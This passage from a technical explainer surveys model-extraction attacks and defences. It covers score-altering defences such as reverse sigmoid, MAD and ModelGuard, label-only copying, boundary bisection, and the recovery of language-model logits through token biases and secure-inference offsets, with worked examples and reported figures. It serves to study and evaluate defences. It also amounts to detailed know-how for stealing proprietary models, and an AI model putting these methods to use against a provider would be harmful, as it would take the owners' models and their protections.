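A provider can block this by fixing the noise for each input, so that repeated queries get the same answer. The copy then reached only 50.3% with sixteen queries per picture. But attackers can instead average the answers to several slightly altered versions of each input, a smoothing attack that *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes.

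Someone who knows the feature vectors and wants only the last layer doesn't need to repeat inputs, because the same weights apply to every input and least squares averages the noise across different inputs. If the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of 1, and the features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the typical error in a weight difference after N queries is about 1.4/√N, or 0.01 for 20,000 queries. This error is the same even if the defence adds identical noise each time an input is repeated.

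### The reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues proposed deceptive noise that depends on the score itself, so it does not average out. The service replaces each score pᵢ with

p̂ᵢ = α(pᵢ − β(σ(γσ⁻¹(pᵢ)) − 1/2))

where σ is the logistic function and σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is its inverse. The number β sets the strength of the change, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the formula lowers scores above one half and raises scores below it.

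Different scores can produce the same output. With β = 0.64 and γ = 0.5, for example, scores of 0.02 and 0.10 both become 0.26 before rescaling. If the model's scores are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, the service returns 0.585, 0.208 and 0.208, and it returns the same values for 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10. The log-ratio of the last two classes should be −1.6 or 1.6, but the attacker gets 0 in both cases.

If every score has two possible originals, an answer with K classes has up to 2ᴷ possible originals, so Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't simply invert the formula. But the ambiguity affects only scores near 0 and 1. In a two-class model with the same settings, any returned score between 0.32 and 0.68 has one possible original. An attacker who knows β and γ and can choose inputs whose returned scores fall in this range could recover the original scores and solve for the weights as usual.

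Lee and colleagues tested the defence on networks for five image tasks and one text task, with 19,200 queries for each copy. The table shows how often each model agreed with the original, undefended one.

| Task | Copy, no defence | Copy, reverse sigmoid | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93% | 68% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 85% |
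| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 2% | 100% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 62% | 37% | 99% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84% | 60% | 100% |

The defence lowered the copy's agreement by more than 20 percentage points on every task, partly because the researchers searched for settings that caused a drop of at least 20%. These settings also changed the scores a great deal. On MNIST the average change was 0.17 per class, or 1.7 over the ten classes, out of a possible 2.

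The reverse sigmoid can change the model's label, although later papers describe it as preserving the label. On CIFAR-10, the defended model gave a different label from the original on 15% of the test pictures. This can happen when the model is unsure. With the settings in the example above, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.307 before rescaling and a score of 0 becomes 0.32, so a class that scored 0 can end up ahead of the most likely one.

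Lee and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network to recover the original scores from the altered ones, using 16,670 real pairs of altered and original scores, and then trained a copy of the model on the recovered scores. The copy agreed with the original model on only 22% of inputs. When they instead built the reverse sigmoid into the copy itself, agreement was 10%, no better than chance. These results are only weak evidence that the defence is hard to undo, because both attacks did worse than the 40% an attacker got by using the altered scores unchanged.

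### Poisoning the copy's training

An attacker who trains a copy of the network adjusts the copy's weights in small steps. The step after one answer is Σₖ pₖgₖ, where pₖ is the returned score for class k and gₖ is the direction that most increases the copy's log-probability for that class. A provider can therefore change the step by changing the scores.

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) introduces MAD (maximising angular deviation), which chooses scores that turn the attacker's training step as far as possible from its true direction. The total change in the scores, Σₖ|p̂ₖ − pₖ|, can't exceed a limit, ε. The provider doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it computes the directions with a stand-in network. A stand-in with random weights worked best.

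To find the new scores, the provider works out the step the copy would take if each class in turn had all the probability. It picks the class whose step deviates most and moves some probability to it. Suppose the true scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the provider picks the third class, and ε is 0.45. The service then returns 0.525, 0.15 and 0.325. With ε = 0.9 it would return 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, which changes the label. A variant called MAD-argmax never changes the label.

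MAD is less suited to stopping equation solving. In the example with ε = 0.45, the log-ratio of the third class to the first is −0.48 instead of −1.95, but the log-ratio of the second to the first is still exactly correct because the provider has shrunk both scores by the same factor. With many classes, most of the equations from each answer would be correct, and an attacker might be able to find and discard the few that don't fit. MAD-argmax leaves fewer equations correct because it must add at least as much probability to the top class as to any other.

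Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD only against attackers who train a copy of the model. They defended six image classifiers against four such attacks, each with 50,000 queries. On MNIST, MAD reduced the accuracy of the best attack's copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the defended model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On pictures of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the defended model's fell by two points.

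Moderate changes to the scores mostly slow the copy's training. On CIFAR-10, at settings that kept the defended model within 10% of its original accuracy, the copy's training steps deviated from their original direction by an average of 24.9 degrees. A step at that angle still makes about 91% as much progress in the original direction. The average deviation passed 90 degrees only when the defence could make the largest possible change to the scores. Training then made the copy worse. In this test, the defence also had access to the copy's actual weights, which a real provider would not have.

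Ullah and Khojasteh's defence is also meant to disrupt the copy's training, but it changes log-probabilities instead of probabilities. For each class, the provider uses a small private network to estimate how much a training step towards that class would harm a copy. The provider multiplies this estimate, Δᵢ, by a strength λ and adds the result to the log-probability. The error in the attacker's equation is then e = λ(Δᵢ − Δ₁).

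Using the same λ for every input changes many labels. At λ = 0.5, the service returned a different label for 26.1% of CIFAR-100 inputs. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore cap λ separately for each input, just below the point where another class would overtake the top one. For one picture of a dog, λ = 0.5 would have changed the label to "ship", so the service used 0.49. They prove that the label never changes with this cap.

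The defence lowered the accuracy of copies from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the cap, lowering the copies' accuracy this much would have reduced the defended models' own accuracy by between 22 and 33 percentage points.

Sending more queries would probably not remove this error from the last layer's equations. On average, Δ is close to zero for the top class and strongly positive for unlikely classes, so e shifts the log-ratios in a consistent direction. Repeating a query doesn't help either, because the service always returns the same altered scores for the same input.

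However, Ullah and Khojasteh did not test any attacker who tries to recover the original scores, so they leave open whether one could estimate Δ and subtract it. Their private network also had the same architecture as the copies, which a provider could not count on in practice.

### Attackers who undo the changes

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume a stronger attacker, who knows the defence, can run it on any scores, and tries to recover the original scores before using them.

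They designed one defence for both weight recovery and behaviour copying. Let w be the original's weights and w̃ the copy's. Let L̃ be the copy's loss, measured against the original's true scores, and L₀ the loss of a perfect copy. Then

‖w̃ − w‖² ≥ (2/M)(L̃ − L₀)

where M limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights change. A copy with the wrong scores must therefore have the wrong weights, so the provider can aim to keep the recovered scores as wrong as possible. The inequality gives no guarantee in the other direction. A copy can have perfect scores and different weights, as the earlier example of swapped hidden units shows.

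ModelGuard has two versions. Both keep the label and limit the total change in each answer's scores to ε.

ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker doesn't recover the scores very well. It moves as much probability as the limits allow to the classes with the lowest scores.

ModelGuard-S is meant for attackers who do. For each label, the service keeps a list of past answers. For a new query, it returns the first answer on the list whose scores differ from the true ones by at most ε in total. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. Suppose the first answer on the list has scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A later input's true scores are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, which differ from these by a total of 0.30, so with ε = 1 the service returns the earlier answer. The attacker's equation then combines one input's feature vector with another input's scores.

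The order of the list matters because returning the nearest answer instead of the first would let a new entry change the response to an old query. The attacker could then average the two responses. In a test with 50,000 pictures, 2,335 answers changed when the attacker sent the same pictures again. Averaging reduced the error in those answers from 0.300 to 0.193.

Tang and colleagues compared defences by training copies on 50,000 answers from a network that recognises 256 kinds of object. The original was 85.7% accurate. They limited the total change to about 1 where they could, so their reverse sigmoid was milder than Lee and colleagues' version. The table gives the copy's accuracy for three attacks:

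- **No recovery** uses the scores as they are.
- **D-DAE** trains a network to recover the original scores. The attacker gets examples by running the defence on small models of their own.
- **Partial Bayes** looks up which original scores could have produced the returned ones and averages them.

| Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% |
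| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| MAD, label kept | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

Tests against attackers who treat the altered scores as genuine are a poor measure of a defence's strength. MAD seemed to lower the copied model's performance by 17 percentage points, but the D-DAE attack recovered 14 of them. ModelGuard-W looked like the strongest defence until the partial Bayes attack removed nearly all of its effect.

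The partial Bayes figures are a worst case for the defence, though, because Tang and colleagues kept the lookup table small by filling it with scores close to the true ones, which a real attacker would not know. D-DAE doesn't need this information and still removed most of MAD's protection.

Among the defences that still return scores, ModelGuard-S was most effective against the strongest attack on each data set, but the benefit varied. It lowered the best copy's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6% on the bird pictures, from 66.0% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 87.9% to only 85.4% on CIFAR-10.

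Tang and colleagues therefore recommend ModelGuard-S. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, uses ModelGuard-W in its comparisons because it is better "in most cases". Both judgements fit the figures for the 256-class model, where ModelGuard-W did better against five of the seven attack strategies that Tang and colleagues tried with natural pictures, but much worse against partial Bayes. The worst result matters more to a provider who expects attackers to adapt. ModelGuard-S is also faster, since only MAD and ModelGuard-W noticeably slowed the service's responses.

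ModelGuard-S has a weakness that these tests did not cover. It does not alter an answer that starts a new entry on its list, so if the attacker is the service's first customer, every set of scores they haven't seen before is exact. An attacker who knows the feature vectors could keep only those answers and recover the last layer from n + 1 independent ones. The provider could prevent this by filling the list before opening the service. In a test with ε = 1.5, the list grew only slowly after the first 4,000 queries.

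### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it protects the training examples, which extraction can reveal, but not the model's weights.

In an extreme case, a training program for two-class logistic regression ignores its data and sets every weight and the bias to zero. The program is perfectly private because no training example affects the result. But the model returns 0.5 for every input, so the log-odds are always 0, and an attacker who solves the equations recovers the zero weights exactly.

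Adding noise while training a useful model changes which weights the owner ends up with, but the service then returns exact scores for those weights, so the error term e is zero. Orekondy and colleagues found that differentially private training had to reduce the model's accuracy much more than MAD did to weaken a copy by the same amount.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the weights instead. The service would add enough noise to its answers that an attacker couldn't tell two similar sets of weights apart. They leave open how to do this and how much noise it would need. There would have to be enough noise to cover all of an attacker's queries together, because each answer reveals a little more about the weights.

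### Keeping the label

Most of these defences are label-preserving, or nearly so. MAD-argmax, both versions of ModelGuard, and Ullah and Khojasteh's defence never change the predicted class. Rounding can only create ties, as when scores of 0.40 and 0.36 both become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place. The reverse sigmoid usually keeps the label when one class clearly leads.

Providers have a commercial reason to alter the scores without changing the labels, because customers pay for correct labels. A customer who only wants to know whether a message is spam won't notice if the score drops from 0.95 to 0.7, but will notice if the filter starts letting spam through. Zhao and colleagues describe the general aim as disrupting extraction with as little effect as possible on legitimate users.

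A defence that keeps the predicted label can still cause problems for customers who use the scores. Some treat a low top score as a warning that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Tang and colleagues found that this check still worked well with ModelGuard-S if the total change to the scores stayed below 0.75, and acceptably in most cases up to 1.5.

The exceptions make some correct labels wrong. Ordinary MAD lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in its paper's main examples. *Caliber* uses settings that remove up to a quarter of the model's accuracy in its copying tests, so it proposes applying the defence only to accounts that a detector has flagged. Other accounts would receive the original scores.

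## Why do these defences fail against an attacker who uses only labels?

If a defence alters the confidence scores but keeps the label, every query still gives the attacker a correct label. The case against such defences is a short argument:

1. The defence never changes the predicted class.
2. The attacker can ignore the scores and keep only the class.
3. The defence therefore cannot protect the model better than hiding the scores altogether.
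4. Labels alone are enough to copy the model.

The limit on protection follows logically from the previous two statements. Experiments are needed to find out whether labels are enough, and the answer depends on the model and on how close a copy the attacker needs.

### Defences that change some labels

The argument doesn't strictly apply to defences that sometimes change the label, such as the reverse sigmoid and ordinary MAD, because some of the labels an attacker trains on are then wrong.

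But honest customers receive the wrong labels too. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested three defences that can change labels: MAD, a related method called gradient redirection, and one that gives misleading answers to unusual inputs. None consistently made copies less accurate across the attacks tested. When a copy did lose accuracy, the original usually lost some as well.

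### Why altered scores protect no better than hidden ones

The attacker loses nothing by ignoring the scores, and doesn't need to know whether the provider has altered them. The attacker can train one copy of the model on the scores and another on the labels, using the same set of answers, then see which copy better predicts held-out labels.

If a label-only attack makes a good copy of an undefended model, it makes the same copy after the provider adds a label-preserving defence, because it receives the same labels. The best attack on the defended model is therefore at least as good as the best label-only attack.

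Lee and colleagues, who proposed the reverse sigmoid, accept this. They call using labels only "a lower bound of the optimal attack for an accuracy-preserving defense". They aimed to make the scores so misleading that the attacker has to fall back on labels.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the altered scores cut the copy's agreement from 82% to 40%. A copy trained on labels alone reached 78% with the same number of queries, so an attacker who ignored the scores lost only four percentage points.

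### Finding the decision boundary

Tramèr and colleagues tested label-only attacks on logistic regression, softmax regression and small neural networks, all of which they had also copied using confidence scores. For two-class logistic regression, they used Lowd and Meek's 2005 method, which searches for points on the decision boundary, where w·x + b = 0.

The earlier model, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, predicts the positive class when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. It labels (0, 0) positive and (0, 4) negative, so the boundary crosses the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (0, 2), and gets "negative", so the crossing lies between (0, 0) and (0, 2). Each further query halves the interval. Twenty queries locate the crossing, at (0, 0.5), to within 0.000004. A second search, from (1, 0) to (1, 4), finds another crossing at (1, 2.5).

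Each crossing gives a linear equation:

0.5w₂ + b = 0

w₁ + 2.5w₂ + b = 0

The solution is w₁ = −2w₂ and b = −0.5w₂. Because the model labels (0, 0) positive, b must be positive and w₂ negative. Setting w₂ to −1 gives the original model. Any other negative value multiplies w₁, w₂ and b by the same positive factor, which never changes the predicted class. For a model with d features, the attacker needs d suitable boundary points.

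These searches also recover much of the information in the hidden scores. The distances from (0, 0) and (1, 0) to their crossings are 0.5 and 2.5, which are also the log-odds of the model's scores at those two inputs. In general, distances in a fixed direction are proportional to the log-odds. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, make a similar point about the shortest distance to the boundary, which equals the size of the log-odds divided by the length of w. For this kind of model, an attacker without the scores needs a line search to learn what one query used to reveal.

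Across the six logistic regression models that Tramèr and colleagues copied, the Lowd-Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Equation solving needed 41 on average, so using only labels took about 50 times as many queries. A gap of this size is unsurprising, because a label from a two-class model contains at most one bit of information, while a number with 16 significant digits can contain about 53.

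### Training a copy on labels

The other label-only attacks in the 2016 paper are retraining attacks. The simplest trains a copy of the model on the labels it returns for random inputs. Most random inputs are far from the boundary, so their labels do little to locate it. If a model has one input between 0 and 1 and changes class at some threshold, ten queries that each halve the remaining range locate the threshold to within 0.001, whereas random sampling takes about 2,000 queries on average.

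Adaptive retraining chooses its queries more carefully:

1. Send a batch of random inputs and train a copy on the labels.
2. Find inputs about which the copy is least certain, which are those near the copy's own decision boundary.
3. Send those inputs to the service and retrain the copy on all the labels collected so far.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

The attacker uses the copy to find uncertain inputs, so finding them takes no queries. For logistic regression, adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average, or about 20 per unknown, to match the original on over 99% of tested inputs. It did better than the Lowd-Meek attack when queries were scarce, but Lowd-Meek was clearly better when there were enough queries for a line search in every dimension.

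Adaptive retraining also works in some cases where the Lowd-Meek attack does not. If the service itself converts categorical inputs to zeros and ones, the attacker can't move smoothly through the feature space, so line searches fail. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining was about as accurate with this restriction as without it.

The Lowd-Meek attack doesn't apply to models with more than two classes either, so the researchers used retraining for softmax regression. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the largest model. Their equation-solving attack had needed a hundredth as many, and the log-ratio method needs only 49 queries on average.

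An attacker who sees only labels has the small advantage of not needing to find out whether the service uses a softmax or one-vs-rest model, because both predict the class with the highest logit.

For networks with 20 hidden units, 100 queries per parameter came to 108,200 queries on average. The copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of random ones. The paper labels these figures as errors, R_test and R_unif, but they must be agreement rates, since it presents the attack as a success and errors that high would mean the copies almost never matched the originals. Adaptive retraining gave little benefit over random queries here, perhaps because a network's boundary is curved and the attacker needs many points to trace it.

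Lee and colleagues made similar comparisons on larger networks. On the MNIST digits, a copy trained on the scores for 300 pictures reached 97% agreement with the original, while a copy trained on only the labels for 19,200 pictures reached 96%. On CIFAR-10, reaching 78% agreement took 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with only labels.

| Model | With scores | With labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
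| Logistic regression, Lowd-Meek | 41 | 2,050 | 50 |
| Logistic regression, adaptive retraining | 41 | 827 | 20 |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | 100 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20 |
| MNIST network | 300 | 19,200 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 4,800 | 19,200 | 4 |

The ratios are rough because the copies being compared are not always equally good. The small networks reached over 99.9% agreement when the attacker used scores, but only about 99% when the attacker used labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that their defence slows an informed attacker by "up to" 64 times, but this is their most favourable result. On CIFAR-10, the harder task, it slowed the attacker by only a factor of four.

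These comparisons also give a rough estimate of how many labels an attacker would need if they already had the lower layers. With a frozen public encoder, the last layer is an ordinary logistic or softmax regression on known features. BERT-base with two classes has 769 unknown differences, so at 20 queries per unknown the attack would take about 15,000 labels instead of 769 sets of scores. This extrapolation may not hold, because the attacker would have to find real sentences near the boundary and BERT's features may behave differently from those in the 2016 models.

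### Larger networks

Sending 100 queries per parameter is impractical against a modern network, since a network with a million weights would take 100 million queries. Recent label-only attacks use far fewer but produce a less faithful copy. The survey *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) covers published attacks that train a copy and groups them by query budget, from under 10,000 to over a million.

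Raj and colleagues allowed the attacker 5,000 label-only queries, because medical images are scarce. One of their targets was a network that looks for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker took unlabelled frames from public ultrasound videos, sent 5,000 of them to the network and trained a first copy on the labels it returned. This copy then helped to label the remaining frames, and the attacker trained a second copy on the original 5,000 frames plus those with the most confident guesses.

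The best copy agreed with the original on 80.3% of test images. Without the extra frames, the same method of choosing queries gave 68.9%. Another copy diagnosed 77.0% of the images correctly, compared with 90.2% for the original and about 70% for each of two radiologists. The published percentages all fit a test set of 122 images, so a difference of a few points between copies means little. Even the best copy was far from the near-perfect agreement of the 2016 attacks.

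High accuracy can also wrongly suggest that an attacker has copied a model. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures from an image generator, then refined the networks with labels from the target. In their main results on CIFAR-10, the network reached 81.5% accuracy after 5,000 queries, against 93.9% for the target. But it had already reached 80.6% before sending any queries, by learning from the class names and the generator's pictures. The labels contributed more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000.

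The largest examples of copying from outputs involve language models. A model's text is a sequence of chosen tokens, which are similar to labels, although the model may not always choose the most likely token. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train their own models on them.

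Anthropic doesn't mention scores, and Claude probably returned none, since Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did not count Anthropic among the providers that still offered log-probabilities in 2025. But the companies wanted skills such as coding, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the resulting models agree with Claude. These campaigns are therefore evidence that text is useful for training a competing model, not that it produces a faithful copy.

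### What a higher cost achieves

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to make copying impossible. If an attack takes 50 to 100 times as many queries, it may no longer be worth the money.

Withholding confidence scores is most likely to deter an attacker who wants to avoid fees. For the softmax models, returning only labels raises the number of predictions needed to break even from 260 to 26,000. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that label-only attacks on neural networks would save money over paying for the service.

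Copying a small model is still cheap in absolute terms, though. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, 26,000 queries cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost about $11. Lee and colleagues give prices of $1 to $10 per thousand queries for image services, so their 19,200 MNIST queries would cost between $19 and $192. Someone trying to evade a fraud detector could easily find that worth paying.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies that train language models on the outputs of American ones develop their models much faster and spend less. Training a leading model without such outputs is extremely expensive, so copying can still save money even if queries become much more expensive.

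Making copying harder can still be a sensible goal. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. If copiers still need the same amount of data, they need 10 to 100 times the effort to collect it, similar to the effect of removing the scores in the 2016 experiments.

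Defenders can also point out that a copy trained on labels differs from the original, because it learns the predicted classes before it learns the scores. Lee and colleagues found that, even after 19,200 queries, their label-only copy matched the original's scores less closely than a copy trained on scores did. Training on labels also doesn't reveal the original weights. Ito and colleagues have extracted small networks from labels by other means, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that this can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

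How much this protects the owner depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants free predictions needs only the labels. A rough copy can be enough for evasion, which means altering an input so that the original model misclassifies it. Shi and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures slightly until their copy misclassified them, then sent them to the original. When they had built the copy through a label-only attack with 150,000 queries, 64% to 71% of these pictures also fooled the original, depending on the alteration method.

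Label-preserving defences therefore fail if they are meant to prevent copying, or to protect a model better than hiding its scores would. They can still delay an attacker, but at most by the extra queries needed to copy the model from labels instead of scores. A provider could get that full delay by returning only labels, so the reason to alter the scores instead is to leave customers some information about the model's confidence.

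### The same weakness in membership inference

Researchers found the same flaw in defences against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so early attacks relied on high scores. A defence called MemGuard alters the scores to hide this difference but leaves the label unchanged.

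Choquette-Choo and colleagues got round these defences by adding random noise to many copies of an example and counting how often the predicted class stayed the same. Training examples tend to be further from the decision boundary than other examples, so their predicted class changes less often. The table shows how often each attack correctly distinguished training examples from others, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

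| Data | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital records) | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only one. As with model extraction, an attacker who sees only labels needs more queries, and these tests used 10,000. On a CIFAR-10 model, a more careful search for the boundary matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries per example, which the researchers estimate would cost about $0.25. The models were trained on small datasets and overfit heavily, so all these attacks would probably do worse on a well-trained commercial model.

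Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence "confidence masking" and suggest detecting it by comparing score-based attacks with a trivial baseline, which counts an example as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. On the Texas data, this baseline was right 73.9% of the time, with or without MemGuard. A score-based attack that does much worse has not been adapted to the defence, so its failure is no evidence of privacy. In tests of extraction defences, a copy trained on labels can serve as a similar baseline.

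## Can labels alone reveal the last layer's exact weights?

A copy trained on labels usually ends up with different weights from the original. But an attacker who knows the feature vectors can turn labels into equations and solve them for the last layer. At best, this recovers the exact weights except for their overall scale and the common shift. The shift can't be recovered from confidence scores either.

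### Equations from the decision boundary

At a point on the boundary between classes i and j, the two classes have equal logits:

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

This is a linear equation in the weight and bias differences. As in the Lowd-Meek attack, the attacker can find boundary points by bisection.

The layer from the earlier example, with two features and three classes, gives the label class 2 at (0, 0) and class 3 at (0, 1). After 20 queries, the attacker has located the point between them where the label changes, at about (0, 0.267), to within a millionth.

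Points on one boundary determine the difference between its two classes only up to scale, because multiplying the whole difference by any positive number leaves every equation true. The table shows what the attacker learns from two points on each of the other boundaries, where α and β are unknown positive numbers.

| Boundary | Points found | Weight difference | Bias difference |
|---|---|---|---|
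| classes 1 and 2 | (−1, −0.5), (−2, −1.5) | w₂ − w₁ = α(1, −1) | b₂ − b₁ = 0.5α |
| classes 1 and 3 | (−1, −0.1), (−2, −0.35) | w₃ − w₁ = β(−0.25, 1) | b₃ − b₁ = −0.15β |

At (0, 0.267), classes 2 and 3 have the same logit, so both exceed class 1's logit by the same amount. That amount is 0.233α for class 2 and 0.117β for class 3, so β = 2α. Setting α to 1 gives the true differences, (1, −1) and (−0.5, 2), but the attacker cannot determine from the labels that 1 is the right value.

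In general, a layer with c classes and n features takes at least (c − 1)(n + 1) − 1 boundary points, which is five in this example. A layer with 1,000 classes and 512 features would take 512,486 points, or about ten million queries at 20 queries per point. If the model returns every score, 513 queries are enough.

In a deep network with public lower layers, the attacker doesn't need to choose h. They can gradually blend one image into another, find the blend at which the label changes, and run that blend through the lower layers to get its feature vector. Text is harder because one sentence can't be gradually blended into another.

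### What labels never reveal

Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by the same positive number λ multiplies every logit by λ. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the highest logit stays the highest and no label changes. Biswas and colleagues combine this scaling with the common shift. For any positive λ, any vector v and any number s, replacing each wᵢ with λwᵢ + v and each bᵢ with λbᵢ + s preserves every label.

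The scale does affect the confidence scores. At (0, 0), the example layer's scores are 0.295, 0.486 and 0.219. If the owner multiplied all the weights and biases by ten, the scores would be 0.007, 0.993 and 0.0003, but the label would still be class 2. An attacker with only labels therefore can't tell a model with moderate scores from one with scores near 0 and 1. One exact score for the top class would normally reveal the scale, because that score keeps rising as the scale increases.

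Labels can also leave more than the scale unknown. In the example layer, class 1 has the highest score only where the first feature is below −0.467. If the features came from ReLU units, they would never be negative, so the service would never return class 1. The attacker could find only the boundary between classes 2 and 3, and would learn nothing about class 1 except that its score is never the highest.

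A similar problem arises when some classes share no boundary. Suppose a layer has one feature, and the label is class 1 when the feature is below 2, class 2 when it is between 2 and 5, and class 3 when it is above 5. The logit difference between classes 1 and 2 can then have any positive scale, and so can the difference between classes 2 and 3. The labels don't fix the ratio of these scales because classes 1 and 3 share no boundary.

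### Measuring logits with a known offset

An attacker who can add a known number to a logit can recover the scale as well. At (0, 0), class 2 in the example layer has a logit of 0.7 and class 3 has −0.1. If the attacker adds a gradually increasing offset to class 3's logit, the label changes when the offset reaches 0.8, the gap between the two logits. If all the weights and biases were twice as large, the label would change at 1.6 instead.

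Each bisection over the offset therefore gives the attacker a log-ratio that they would otherwise calculate from two scores. The linear equations for known feature vectors then apply as before, leaving only the common shift unknown.

Some language-model services have offered offsets of this kind, called token biases. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover logits from the chosen token alone. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picked the token with the highest logit, and searched for the smallest bias that made it pick another token. Searching one token at a time took 10 queries per logit and gave about 7 bits of precision.

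Their best method biases many tokens at once. From each answer, the attacker learns that the returned token's biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, which gives hundreds of inequalities. The attacker chooses the next biases to make the next returned token as hard to predict as possible. This method took 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, while the method that reads the top five log-probabilities took a quarter of a query per logit for 23 bits.

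No label-only method could do much better. If customers can bias 300 tokens at a time, each answer names one of them and gives at most about 8 bits of information. Under the simplifying assumption that logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, recovering a logit to 18 bits of precision takes at least three queries. If the lower layers are private, the attacker can still recover W only up to multiplication by the unknown matrix G.

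In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) used offsets against a different kind of service, secure inference, which lets a customer use a model without showing the input to its provider. In the protocols they attacked, the server computes the linear layers on encrypted numbers, and the two sides compute the nonlinear steps together. For these steps, each side holds one share of every intermediate value, and neither share alone reveals the value. A customer who adds a number to their share also adds it to the true value, and the server can't detect this.

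To extract the last layer, the customer first sets all the layer's input features to zero, so the logits equal the biases. The offsets at which the label changes then give the bias differences. Next, the customer sets one feature to a known value, leaves the rest at zero, and repeats the search to get that feature's weight differences.

Chen and Fan used another routine for the earlier layers. On ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, their attack took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the average relative error in the weights was about 0.004%. At that rate, the whole network would take about 540 million queries. Depth doesn't make the attack harder, because the customer can access each layer separately. But the attack works only on protocols that rely on the customer to follow the rules, and ordinary prediction services don't give customers access to intermediate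 values.

### Finding hidden units from bends in the boundary

Without offsets or public lower layers, the attacker has to recover the lower layers from labels before solving for the last one. In the attacks on ReLU networks described earlier, the attacker looks for kinks in the scores. An attacker with only labels can find where the decision boundary bends, but can't see those kinks directly.

A ReLU network computes a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off, so its decision boundary is flat within any region where this holds. The boundary usually changes direction where it crosses into a region where a unit has switched.

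In the toy mail filter, the boundary between advertising and personal mail follows the line

links = marks + 0.5

when the number of exclamation marks is negative, and

links = 1.5 × marks + 0.5

when it is between 0 and 1. The bend is at zero marks, where the second unit switches on. An attacker can see it only by sending a negative number of exclamation marks, which no real message contains.

The filter's first unit causes no bend because it switches where links and marks are equal, and the label there is always "personal". Removing the ReLU from this unit would change some scores but no labels, so no label-only attack could detect the difference.

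Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use bends to recover a network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input:

1. Find a boundary point by bisection and follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. To do this, move slightly along one input and search for the distance along another that leads back to the boundary.
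3. Work out where the two flat pieces meet. If the network has d inputs, this intersection has d − 2 dimensions and lies inside the surface where the unit switches, which has d − 1.
4. Find another bend caused by the same unit, which usually supplies the missing dimension. The surface gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor.
5. Find the sign of that factor, which determines on which side the unit is on. Follow the boundary both ways from the bend until a unit in a later layer switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the unit is on, because its output then adds to the changes in later layers.

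The last step usually, but not always, gives the right answer, so the attacker repeats it at about 100 to 1,000 bends per unit and takes a majority vote.

### What researchers have extracted

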